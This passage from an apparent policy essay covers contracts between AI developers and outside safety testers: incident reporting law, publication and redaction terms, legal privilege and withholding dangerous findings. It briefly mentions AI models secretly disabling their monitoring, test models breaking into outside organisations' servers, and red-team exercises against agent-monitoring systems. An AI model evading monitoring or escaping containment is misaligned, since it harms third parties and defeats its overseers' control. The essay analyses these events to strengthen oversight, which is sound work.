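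Deception is a partial exception. The fourth trigger excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and FindLaw shows the same wording in the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers. If testers set out to see whether a model would disable its monitoring, and it does, the developer has nothing to report. But if the model secretly disables its monitoring during a test of its hacking skills, the test wasn't designed to elicit that. The developer might then have to report it if the behaviour also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, though a court could read the exclusion more broadly. The parties can at least avoid arguing about what a test was designed to elicit by writing it down beforehand.

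Other duties apply to test results less directly. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, the RAISE Act requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Giving a model to a tester doesn't count as releasing it, so the developer doesn't have to publish these summaries during the engagement. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban applies during the engagement because it doesn't depend on a release.

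If the developer keeps the model for its own staff, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A severe finding from January might reach a state official in spring, as a line in that summary. The public would learn of it only if the developer released the model. This is better than nothing, but too slow for an attack that already works on other companies' products.

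The EU asks for more before release. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* (July 2026) says that developers must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before putting them on the EU market. Developers that follow the code of practice also give a report on each model, when they release it, to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. They include any available reports by independent external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract can therefore keep a tester's report from the regulator, though it can't waive the developer's own duty to report incidents. Testers should ask for a clause that lets the AI Office see their full report.

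### The Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic

The test incidents of summer 2026, in which models from both companies broke into outside organisations, raised the question of how far EU law applies to testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor people's use of models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

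These are requests, and the Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* also notes. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

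The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers told reporters in October that it puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and these tests reached the real world by accident. It would be odd for a company to lose the exemption because its containment failed, but perhaps at least as odd for it to keep the exemption after its model had broken into someone else's servers.

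People familiar with the case gave Bloomberg another theory, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines lend this some support because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, long before release. The exemption would also be a weaker defence for any tests on models the companies had already released.

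A break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code allows five days to report it. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by 24 July, so if the code applied, a first report to the AI Office was due by 29 July, the day before Anthropic told the public. If the exemption applied, there may have been no such deadline.

Even a ruling against the companies would mostly concern tests that went wrong, and might not create a duty to report a test that worked as planned and found that a model could help someone build a weapon. A contract can already require the developer to tell a named authority about any severe finding within five days, and allow the tester to do so if the developer misses the deadline.

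## Who decides what is published?

The contract's publication terms determine whether a tester can tell the public about a severe finding, because a right to tell regulators doesn't include a right to publish. The terms can give the developer a veto over the whole report, leave the tester free to publish everything, or fall somewhere in between. They also affect what readers can infer from a favourable report.

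### From veto to free publication

| Terms | What the developer can do | What a reader can infer from a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Full veto | Stop the report for any reason | The developer was willing to let people read it |
| Approval of each report | Hold the report back until it accepts the text | Both sides could live with the wording |
| Redaction without notice | Delete passages without readers knowing | The remaining text is favourable, but the original may not have been |
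| Redaction with a redaction statement | Delete passages, though the tester can tell readers so | The tester stands by the conclusion, but readers may be unable to check it |
| Time-limited review for confidential details | Remove agreed kinds of secrets before a deadline | The developer couldn't cut a finding merely because it was embarrassing |
| Free publication | Comment, at most | The tester believes the result, which is as good as the tester's methods and access |

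A veto and a right of approval differ mainly in what happens when the developer doesn't reply. Under a veto, the tester can publish unless the developer objects, whereas a right of approval requires the tester to wait until the developer agrees. An overworked legal department can therefore block a report unintentionally by never responding.

The terms that give the developer the most control aren't always the worst for someone reading a particular report. Suppose testers write reports on 1,000 systems, and 100 of the reports contain a passage that would alarm readers. If developers veto those 100, the public sees 900 accurate, favourable reports. If developers secretly delete the alarming passages instead, the public sees 1,000 favourable reports, of which 100 are misleading. The veto still does harm, because the public hears nothing about the 100 systems with alarming results.

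A veto often leads to secret redaction. The developer can offer to allow publication if the tester drops one paragraph, and a tester with months of work at stake may agree. A right of approval makes this bargain even easier to propose.

In a redaction statement, the tester publicly states what rights the developer had, whether the developer used them, and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. In the example, the statement would let readers identify the 100 altered reports, though developers would also have cut genuine secrets from some harmless ones. Readers would have to decide how much to trust the tester's account of which reports were which.

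Time-limited review reduces the developer's power further. The developer can remove only agreed categories of information, such as details of a model's design or training data, and it loses that right if it misses the deadline. Ten working days is probably enough for an ordinary report. The categories need careful wording, because one like "commercially sensitive information" could cover any unfavorable finding.

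If testers can publish whatever they find, readers don't have to worry that the developer edited the report, but the developer may give those testers less access. A tester who can publish anything but can use only the public product might learn less than one who works inside the company and lets it cut parts of the report. The best terms for readers are therefore the least restrictive ones under which the developer will still grant the access the test needs.

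### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic may already have been changing its position when Reuters reported on 13 October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over publication. According to Stan's summary, two anonymous people said that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

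The companies disputed only part of this. Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and what to publish. It reviews reports from new firms and must approve them until those firms understand its models. OpenAI told Reuters that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

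By its own account, Anthropic has a right of approval over reports from new firms. A comment period would deal with new firms' misunderstandings of a complicated system. Anthropic could point out mistakes, and the firm could correct them or publish the objection alongside its report. A right of approval goes further, and it applies to the firms whose independence readers have had the least chance to judge. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. If Faculty counts as a new firm, readers of its first reports won't know how far a favourable result reflects Faculty's own judgement.

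The weak point in OpenAI's limited statement about redaction is the word "large", because a short cut can matter more than a long one. For example, if a company has promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain score, deleting that one number removes most of the report's value. The contract should let the tester mention any cut that affects a reader's view of the conclusions, whatever its length.

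The contract that Reuters saw is much more open. Stan summarises it as letting testers publish confidential details without consent. Taken literally, that is close to free publication and goes beyond what either company described in its reply. But a one-sentence summary may leave out conditions, such as a duty to consult the company first or a limit to details that bear on safety. The summary also describes what existing users of the contract allow, and doesn't establish that Anthropic or OpenAI is among them. Testers can reasonably cite the contract as a sign that some developers accept such terms, but they should read the clause itself before copying it.

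### What happened to METR's reports

METR's work with Anthropic provides the most useful public record of how publication terms operate, because METR disclosed the terms. They varied considerably within a single year. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. METR didn't need approval for the *Frontier Risk Report* in May, but companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR pointed out only the redactions it considered important enough to mention.

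A summary of tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, followed a different procedure. METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's own report on the model. Each side could in effect refuse the other's wording. METR's approval should mean that the summary contains nothing METR thinks is false, but readers can't tell what the first draft included. METR did disclose this arrangement in a note at the top.

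On 14 October METR published a general approach to risk assessment that included a transparency policy. The next day Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR, which included what *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes as employee-level access to internal systems. METR would publish its results, but Anthropic kept a right to redact non-public information. METR later said that, under its general approach, it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information.

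METR's next report, on 20 October, still followed older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, none of which altered a conclusion.

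The review was critical. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Publication of such a critical review despite the developer's veto is better evidence of tolerance than any number of favourable reports would be. It doesn't show how often Anthropic has used a veto elsewhere, since a blocked report leaves no public trace. Testers who know about the veto may also soften a draft before the company sees it, and a statement about changes made during the company's review wouldn't cover that. The bluntness of this review suggests that Jurkovic and colleagues held back little.

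The veto is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic told Reuters a week earlier, that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. METR was one of those evaluators. Timing probably explains the difference, because Anthropic had engaged the authors before it announced the new arrangement, and METR expected future work to have other terms. Anthropic may also have been describing its usual behaviour rather than its contractual rights. The rights matter more to a tester, because a developer is most likely to depart from its usual behaviour when a finding is unusually bad.

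METR published its reports of 5 November under the new terms. One, with most of its evidence missing, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

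METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Because some cuts were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information, METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

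The redaction statement in the other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives Anthropic the same rights but mentions no comparable loss of evidence. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version, released in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure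 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2. Readers found out because METR had seen the private version and could write about it.

Anthropic left the October review intact but removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, even though it had stronger rights over the October review. This was probably because of what METR had seen. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had months of data and interviews that contained far more secrets. So a report without redactions isn't necessarily more informative than a heavily redacted one. Outsiders couldn't check most of the working in the November assessment, but it gave them an independent estimate of something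 they could hardly have measured themselves.

### The developers' case for control

Reuters describes AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations, and part of that value lies in methods that a competitor could copy. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and publication generally ends the protection. Even if a court awards damages for a careless disclosure, competitors who read it will still know the method. Some review before publication is therefore reasonable when testers have worked with internal information.

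Anthropic gave safety as part of its reason for the November cuts. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down, and releasing techniques that speed up research would have worked against that. The cuts also protected Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for a particular passage. But a company could sincerely hold both reasons, and the safety reason would apply even to a developer with no interest in profit.

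The companies also worry that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having a company's employees watch embedded teams as they work and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

A ban on simultaneous work is sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations could exclude the most experienced testers. METR's *Updates* list a three-week exercise against Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, published in March 2026, and a similar one at OpenAI in October. METR learned about both companies' defences within a year, and few organisations could do that work. Observers can keep testers out of unrelated files, but employees may speak less openly when observers are present. A team trying to evade a company's monitoring also shouldn't have to demonstrate each attempt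 to the people who run that monitoring.

Theft is another danger. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believed that nobody had reached sensitive information, but it treated both attacks as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

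None of these risks justifies giving developers a veto over reports. An evaluator who joins a competitor takes the same knowledge whether or not a report was published, and a thief can steal unpublished notes. Developers can address those risks with security requirements, limits on what each tester sees and a waiting period before a tester works for a rival. A veto protects only against the publication of secrets in a report, and a right to remove those secrets by a set deadline does the same.

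Deciding what to publish is harder when a company's secret is also the evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. How much overlap there is depends on the test. An assessment of how fast a company's research is going draws on its unreleased models and working methods, which a rival would like to know about. A test of whether a chatbot's safeguards stop people getting help with a weapon reveals much less about how the company trained it. Some material from such a test is too dangerous to publish, but that is a separate reason for removing it and needs a separate clause. A developer is asking for more than it needs if it cites the November assessment as a precedent for broad redaction in an ordinary red-teaming contract.

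### Cotra's case for public evidence

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity while working at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, which she calls evidence transparency. Outside scientists will still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying about what they saw, but they should be able to read a report and form their own view on difficult scientific questions without relying on the evaluators' judgement.

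Cotra expects three benefits. First, companies would learn enough about each other's safety practices to try them on their own systems. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange these details in private, so they rely on what others publish. Second, scientists outside the companies could join the debate over safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably favour different trade-offs. Third, readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

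The last argument is particularly strong for the November assessment. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A reader who sees only the conclusion has to accept how METR weighed that evidence. By contrast, if a tester reports that a model gave working instructions in 10 of 200 attempts, the reader can use the result without seeing the instructions. Developers should be allowed to redact less when the conclusion depends on judgement, because the conclusion alone is then less useful.

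Cotra's argument also has a drawback that she only partly addresses. The first benefit depends on competitors learning useful details from public reports, which Anthropic's cuts were meant to prevent. The two aims are compatible if methods that make models safer can be separated from methods that make them more capable. A technique for spotting an agent that hides its actions mostly improves safety. Data on how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research is harder to classify, because it measures a danger, but rivals may also learn from it how to go faster.

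Cotra accepts that complete transparency isn't possible and that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. The remaining disagreement is about who has to justify their position when the developer wants a passage removed. A contract that lets the developer remove anything non-public leaves the tester to argue for each passage that matters, while one that allows only named kinds of secrets requires the developer to explain why a passage qualifies. Cotra's reasons support the second arrangement, which adds little work for the developer when the secret is real.

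A company that can't publish the evidence could still show it to a second evaluator. That wouldn't help scientists elsewhere, but it would test whether the first evaluator's interpretation was the only reasonable one. The second evaluator should write down its own conclusion before reading the first one's.

### Making redaction statements more useful

An accurate redaction statement can still leave readers unable to tell how the cuts changed the balance of evidence. Suppose a report has six reassuring and four worrying pieces of evidence, all equally important, and the developer removes three of the worrying ones. Readers see six reassuring pieces and one worrying one. If the statement gives only the number of cuts, the original could have had anywhere from six reassuring pieces and four worrying ones to nine reassuring and one worrying. If the tester can also say that all three cuts made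 the system look safer, readers can work out that the original had six reassuring pieces and four worrying ones.

The rights that METR described for its November reports let it say whether its findings depended on redacted information, but don't expressly let it say whether that information was favorable or unfavorable. Contracts should include that second right, because a tester can usually exercise it without revealing the secret. Jurkovic and colleagues did something similar in October, when they explained that examples Anthropic had left out of the public version of its own report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

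Testers can also check whether redactions were justified, as METR has done for Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) looked at five redactions in Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. An earlier draft of that review (METR, 2026) lists scope, justification, balance and materiality as the four criteria for judging redactions. A contract most needs to include materiality, which is whether the missing text would matter to a reader's conclusion.

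METR doesn't always check whether a developer's omissions are appropriate. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR told readers that it had not done so for the non-public evidence Anthropic left out. Readers of the earlier reviews might otherwise have assumed that METR approved of the omissions. A redaction statement should therefore mention any check that the tester didn't make.

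For the same engagement, METR (2026) published its original review, an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and an appendix on the differences. In the original, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion for other reasons, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support it and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed after the company responded. This works well when the dispute is over reasoning or mistakes, but not when the first version contains a secret.

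### Secrets that belong to the tester

Testers also want to keep some things private, and their reasons can be as good as a developer's. A test loses much of its value if the developer can train the model on the questions. Suppose 200 attack prompts succeed 20% of the time, and the developer sees 100 of them and blocks exactly those. A repeat test on the full set would measure a 10% success rate, making the model look twice as safe, although new prompts of the same kind would still work 20% of the time.

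When a tester sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers, the developer's logs record them, so the contract should forbid the developer to train on those logs or copy prompts into its filters without the tester's permission. The developer needs some examples to repair a flaw, so the tester can release half of the successful prompts and keep the other half for the repeat test, as Transluce's policy of holding some back allows. An exception for emergencies is sensible, provided the developer tells the tester which prompts it looked at.

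This secrecy also makes the tester harder to check. METR says it used preliminary results from several unreleased tests as part of the evidence for its March review. Cotra acknowledges that when METR investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Neither choice is improper, but readers had to take more on trust, a problem that evidence transparency is supposed to reduce.

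As a partial remedy, the tester can publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test. This is a short code that anyone can recompute from the full set but that doesn't reveal the questions. When the tester later replaces the questions and releases the old ones, readers can confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results. The tester should also list its own omissions next to the developer's in the redaction statement, because readers could otherwise blame the developer for every gap.

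The contract needs a separate clause on confidentiality between developers. A tester that has worked for several companies may recognise a flaw in one model because it saw the same flaw in another. The tester shouldn't reveal the first company's methods, but each contract should let it warn the second company that the flaw exists.

### Testing through lawyers

A developer can sometimes keep results private without a publication clause by having its lawyers hire the tester. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and it can cover communications with an expert who helps the lawyer understand technical facts. A related rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. If a court finds that either rule covers a red-team report, people suing the developer usually can't obtain it.

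Legal privilege can keep a report from readers much as a full veto would. The privilege belongs to the developer, as the lawyers' client, so only the developer can waive it. The tester normally owes the lawyers confidentiality as well. Privilege can be stronger than an ordinary veto because a court may refuse to order a company to hand over a privileged report, even if it would order the company to hand over a confidential one.

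Companies have legitimate reasons to test under legal privilege. A company may look harder for flaws if it knows that an opponent in court can't use a frank description of them, and its lawyers can't advise it properly without knowing the facts. A privileged test that leads to a repair is better than no test. But nobody outside the company should treat such a test as assurance, and the company shouldn't advertise it as an independent evaluation.

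Courts don't automatically let a company keep a security report private because its lawyers commissioned it. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In 2015 a court let the retailer Target keep most of its lawyers' material private after Target had run one investigation for its lawyers and a separate one for ordinary business purposes.

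A routine red-team exercise before a model's release looks more like Capital One's report than Target's legal investigation, because developers test models whether or not they expect a lawsuit. Privilege also protects communications, not the underlying facts. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon, the developer can't make that fact privileged by putting it in a letter to a lawyer, and it must still file any incident report that the law requires. But outsiders who don't know about the test may never think to ask about it.

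A developer that publishes only the favorable parts of a privileged report also takes a risk. Under US federal rules, a party that deliberately reveals part of a privileged document in a federal case may have to reveal other parts on the same subject if fairness requires that they be read together. This rule discourages selective quotation in court, but it offers little protection against selective quotation in a press release if the test never becomes part of a court case.

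Before signing, testers should ask whether the client is a lawyer, because that changes who controls their work. A developer that wants both legal advice and a public report can pay for two separate pieces of work, as Target did. The contract for the public work should state that the developer won't claim privilege over the tester's findings, and that the tester keeps the same right to publish if the developer moves the work to the lawyers after a severe finding.

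## Which findings should be withheld, and from whom?

Some findings are dangerous to publish even when they reveal no company's secrets. If a chatbot gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, publishing them would help a poisoner. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. A contract's dual-use clause addresses this risk by setting out what the tester will withhold and from whom.

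### What the clause has to settle

The parties need to list the subjects that trigger the clause, such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and attacks on power or water supplies. A list is quick to apply, but it misses findings nobody expected. In 2001, scientists working on pest control accidentally found a change to the mousepox virus that overcame vaccination in mice, and others feared that a similar change would make smallpox resistant to vaccines. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* questions whether the US rules of 2012, which relied on lists of pathogens and experiments, would have caught that research. An AI contract therefore also needs a catch-all for any unlisted finding that meets its test for withholding.

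Whether a finding would substantially help an attacker matters more than whether its topic is on the list. A report that a model refused every question about anthrax concerns a biological weapon, but withholding it would make nobody safer. The contract can use this test, but it should also require weighing what defenders would gain from reading the passage.

The reviewer named at signing should apply the test, because a developer may see all bad news about its product as dangerous, and a tester may underrate the danger of its most striking result. The clause should also specify who still receives the withheld material and when the reviewer will reconsider the decision.

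Trade secrets need a separate clause from dangerous findings because they are kept from competitors to protect their owner, while dangerous findings are kept from attackers to protect the public. A competitor's safety team may urgently need to see a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions. If a developer calls a passage too dangerous to publish but also refuses to show it to a rival's safety staff in confidence, its concern is probably commercial, unless it has reason to distrust the rival's security.

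Without that separation, either reason can be used to disguise the other. Suppose a filter misses 30% of dangerous requests. The developer might call that figure a hazard because it would encourage attackers, but attackers can't learn from it how to get past the filter, and customers would want to know it. Testers can also misuse the clause by calling their prompts dangerous when they are only weak. Attaching a reason to every cut lets someone check whether the reason fits.

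Even governments mix security and commercial reasons for withholding information. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires a new review body to publish yearly reports that leave out anything that might compromise national security, research safety, confidential business information or intellectual property. Readers won't be able to tell which reason explains an omission.

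### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists argued publicly for a long time about whether to withhold findings when two laboratories made bird flu more contagious. The H5N1 virus rarely infects people but is often fatal when it does. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. The virus doesn't pass easily between people, and a US research agency paid several groups to find out which genetic changes might allow it to.

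Two groups made flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam started from H5N1, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison made a hybrid of H5N1 and the virus behind the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Kawaoka's hybrid didn't kill the ferrets, however, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. In 2011 Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, didn't know until then that the results were dual-use.

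The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers. The NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, said the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The request wasn't binding, and the board had never made one like it.

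Some people had a good reason to want the missing details. Each of the five genetic changes in Fouchier's virus had already appeared separately in wild viruses, so laboratories that monitor bird flu might have used them as a warning sign. The journals' editors agreed to consider publishing shortened papers, but only if people with a legitimate need could get the full details. NIH said the government was working on a way to give those people secure access, but no such system existed yet.

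Building a system for restricted access in the middle of a dispute proved too hard. Officials would have had to decide who would store the details, who qualified to see them, what would happen to someone who passed them on, and how they would cross borders. In February 2012 a WHO panel backed full publication. It saw legal obstacles to restricted access, including an international agreement that links countries' supply of virus samples to a share in the benefits of the research. Countries that felt excluded might have stopped sending samples.

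The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials had essentially ruled out restricted access by then, so members had to choose between full publication and none. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific clarification.

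The two sides disagreed about what the same data meant. The majority thought Fouchier's mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper wouldn't enable misuse in the near term. The minority thought the virus appeared as dangerous as the natural strain and called the data "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that health agencies could make much use of the details, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring was too slow.

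The lack of a channel for restricted access removed the option the board had preferred in December, but it wasn't the only reason for the reversal. In March the board also had new evidence, including a classified briefing and unpublished data on the virus in the wild. Michael Osterholm, a member who objected to the outcome, wrote that dropping restricted access "kicked the can down the road", because Fouchier already had another result that could raise the same issues.

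*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature*'s editors decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers. Eight months after the vote, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) still found no way to share such results only with selected people who needed them. The choices were open publication or severe restriction, such as classification.

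This problem is easier to manage for the parties to an AI contract. Most of the people who need the details of a jailbreak work at a small number of developers and government institutes. The contract can name them, and the tester can send each one a harmless file before testing starts to check that the secure channel works and that somebody answers.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also had to deal with his own government. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, explains that the American debate surprised Dutch ministers, who saw an export licence as their only instrument. They treated sending the paper to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology.

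Fouchier at first said he would submit the paper without a licence. An official responded that he could face up to six years in prison for this, according to KFF Health News' *Dutch Government Rule Export Permit Required To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Study*. Fouchier then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that a court sided with the government in September 2013, which meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence. An appeal court annulled that ruling in June 2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case to bring. This left Dutch scientists unsure, after three years of litigation, whether export law applied to their papers.

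### US policy since 2012

In March 2012, the board said that dual-use problems should be raised early in a project, and certainly before a paper is ready to publish. The US government had just adopted a policy based on that principle. It required agencies to review the research they funded, identify work on listed pathogens that fell into any of seven types of experiment, and agree on a plan to reduce the risks, including how researchers would communicate the results. The narrow definition at least kept the number of difficult cases small. NIH found 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and put ten of them, or 1.3%, in the category of concern. Seven of the ten involved influenza.

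A 2014 policy gave universities and other research institutions their own review duties. That October, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and flu samples at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for some experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS viruses. In 2017, new guidance replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the review panel considered only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. A 2024 policy was meant to clarify which experiments needed this review. In May 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous work of this kind and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months.

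The current policy, dated 20 July 2026, replaces all four earlier ones. It bans federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Experiments that might meet this definition go to an independent review body, which should advise within 90 days. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition, the scientists must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

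The policy also replaces lists of pathogens with an assessment of each project's risks. That should catch more surprises like mousepox, but broad definitions have a drawback. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy would impede work on infectious diseases. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies.

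The U.S. government asks for little when research is published. Journals "should consider" special review procedures, and authors describe their precautions if a journal asks. A project's safety plan can require the scientists to alert journals before they submit a paper. Under the policy, an information hazard is one of the serious consequences that can make research unacceptable, but more than fourteen years after the bird flu vote, the policy still sets up no channel for sharing details that a journal leaves out.

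US government policy now relies on stopping dangerous experiments before they start. AI testers can't do the same, because anyone can ask a public model the same questions. The policy also does not cover purely computational research unless a country or organisation on a list of concern is involved. For people drafting an AI contract, it is more useful as a source of definitions than as a guide to disclosure.

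### Six things to weigh

The NSABB report suggested four signs that bird flu research might need restricted communication: it could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures were inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. The board thought one of these alone could sometimes decide the matter. AI findings need somewhat different criteria, because a developer can sometimes fix the model and the same attack may work on several products.

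Uplift, the extra ability to do harm, should be measured against what a determined person could find in public sources in several days. The time limit matters because a model that gathers scattered facts into a usable plan saves an attacker real work, even if every fact is public. Repeating a textbook account of how a toxin affects the body gives a poisoner almost nothing, but working out why a particular attempt to make the toxin failed may help a great deal.

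The number of people who could act on the material also matters. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack and 10 already have the skill. Instructions that only a trained chemist can follow might raise that number to 12, while a ready-made program for breaking into computers might raise it to 500. Severity still counts, because two more people who can make a chemical weapon may be worse than 490 more who can vandalise websites.

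If a fix exists, the tester can often wait until the embargo ends to publish the attack. But the attack and the model's output need separate decisions, because blocking a prompt may make the prompt safe to publish but not the bomb instructions it produced.

If a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall it, so an attack on the existing copies will work indefinitely. That seems like a strong reason to withhold findings that would add a dangerous ability the public copies lack, such as instructions for retraining the model to be much better at designing pathogens. It seems a weaker reason to withhold a jailbreak, which may add very little because users can often remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further.

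Attacks that also work on other models usually need a longer wait before publication. If five developers are affected and each has an independent 80% chance of fixing the flaw within a month, the chance that all five fix it in that time is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. A prompt pattern that one company blocked in a week may therefore still be dangerous to publish. But the tester shouldn't wait indefinitely for the slowest company, or a careless developer could keep the finding private by doing nothing.

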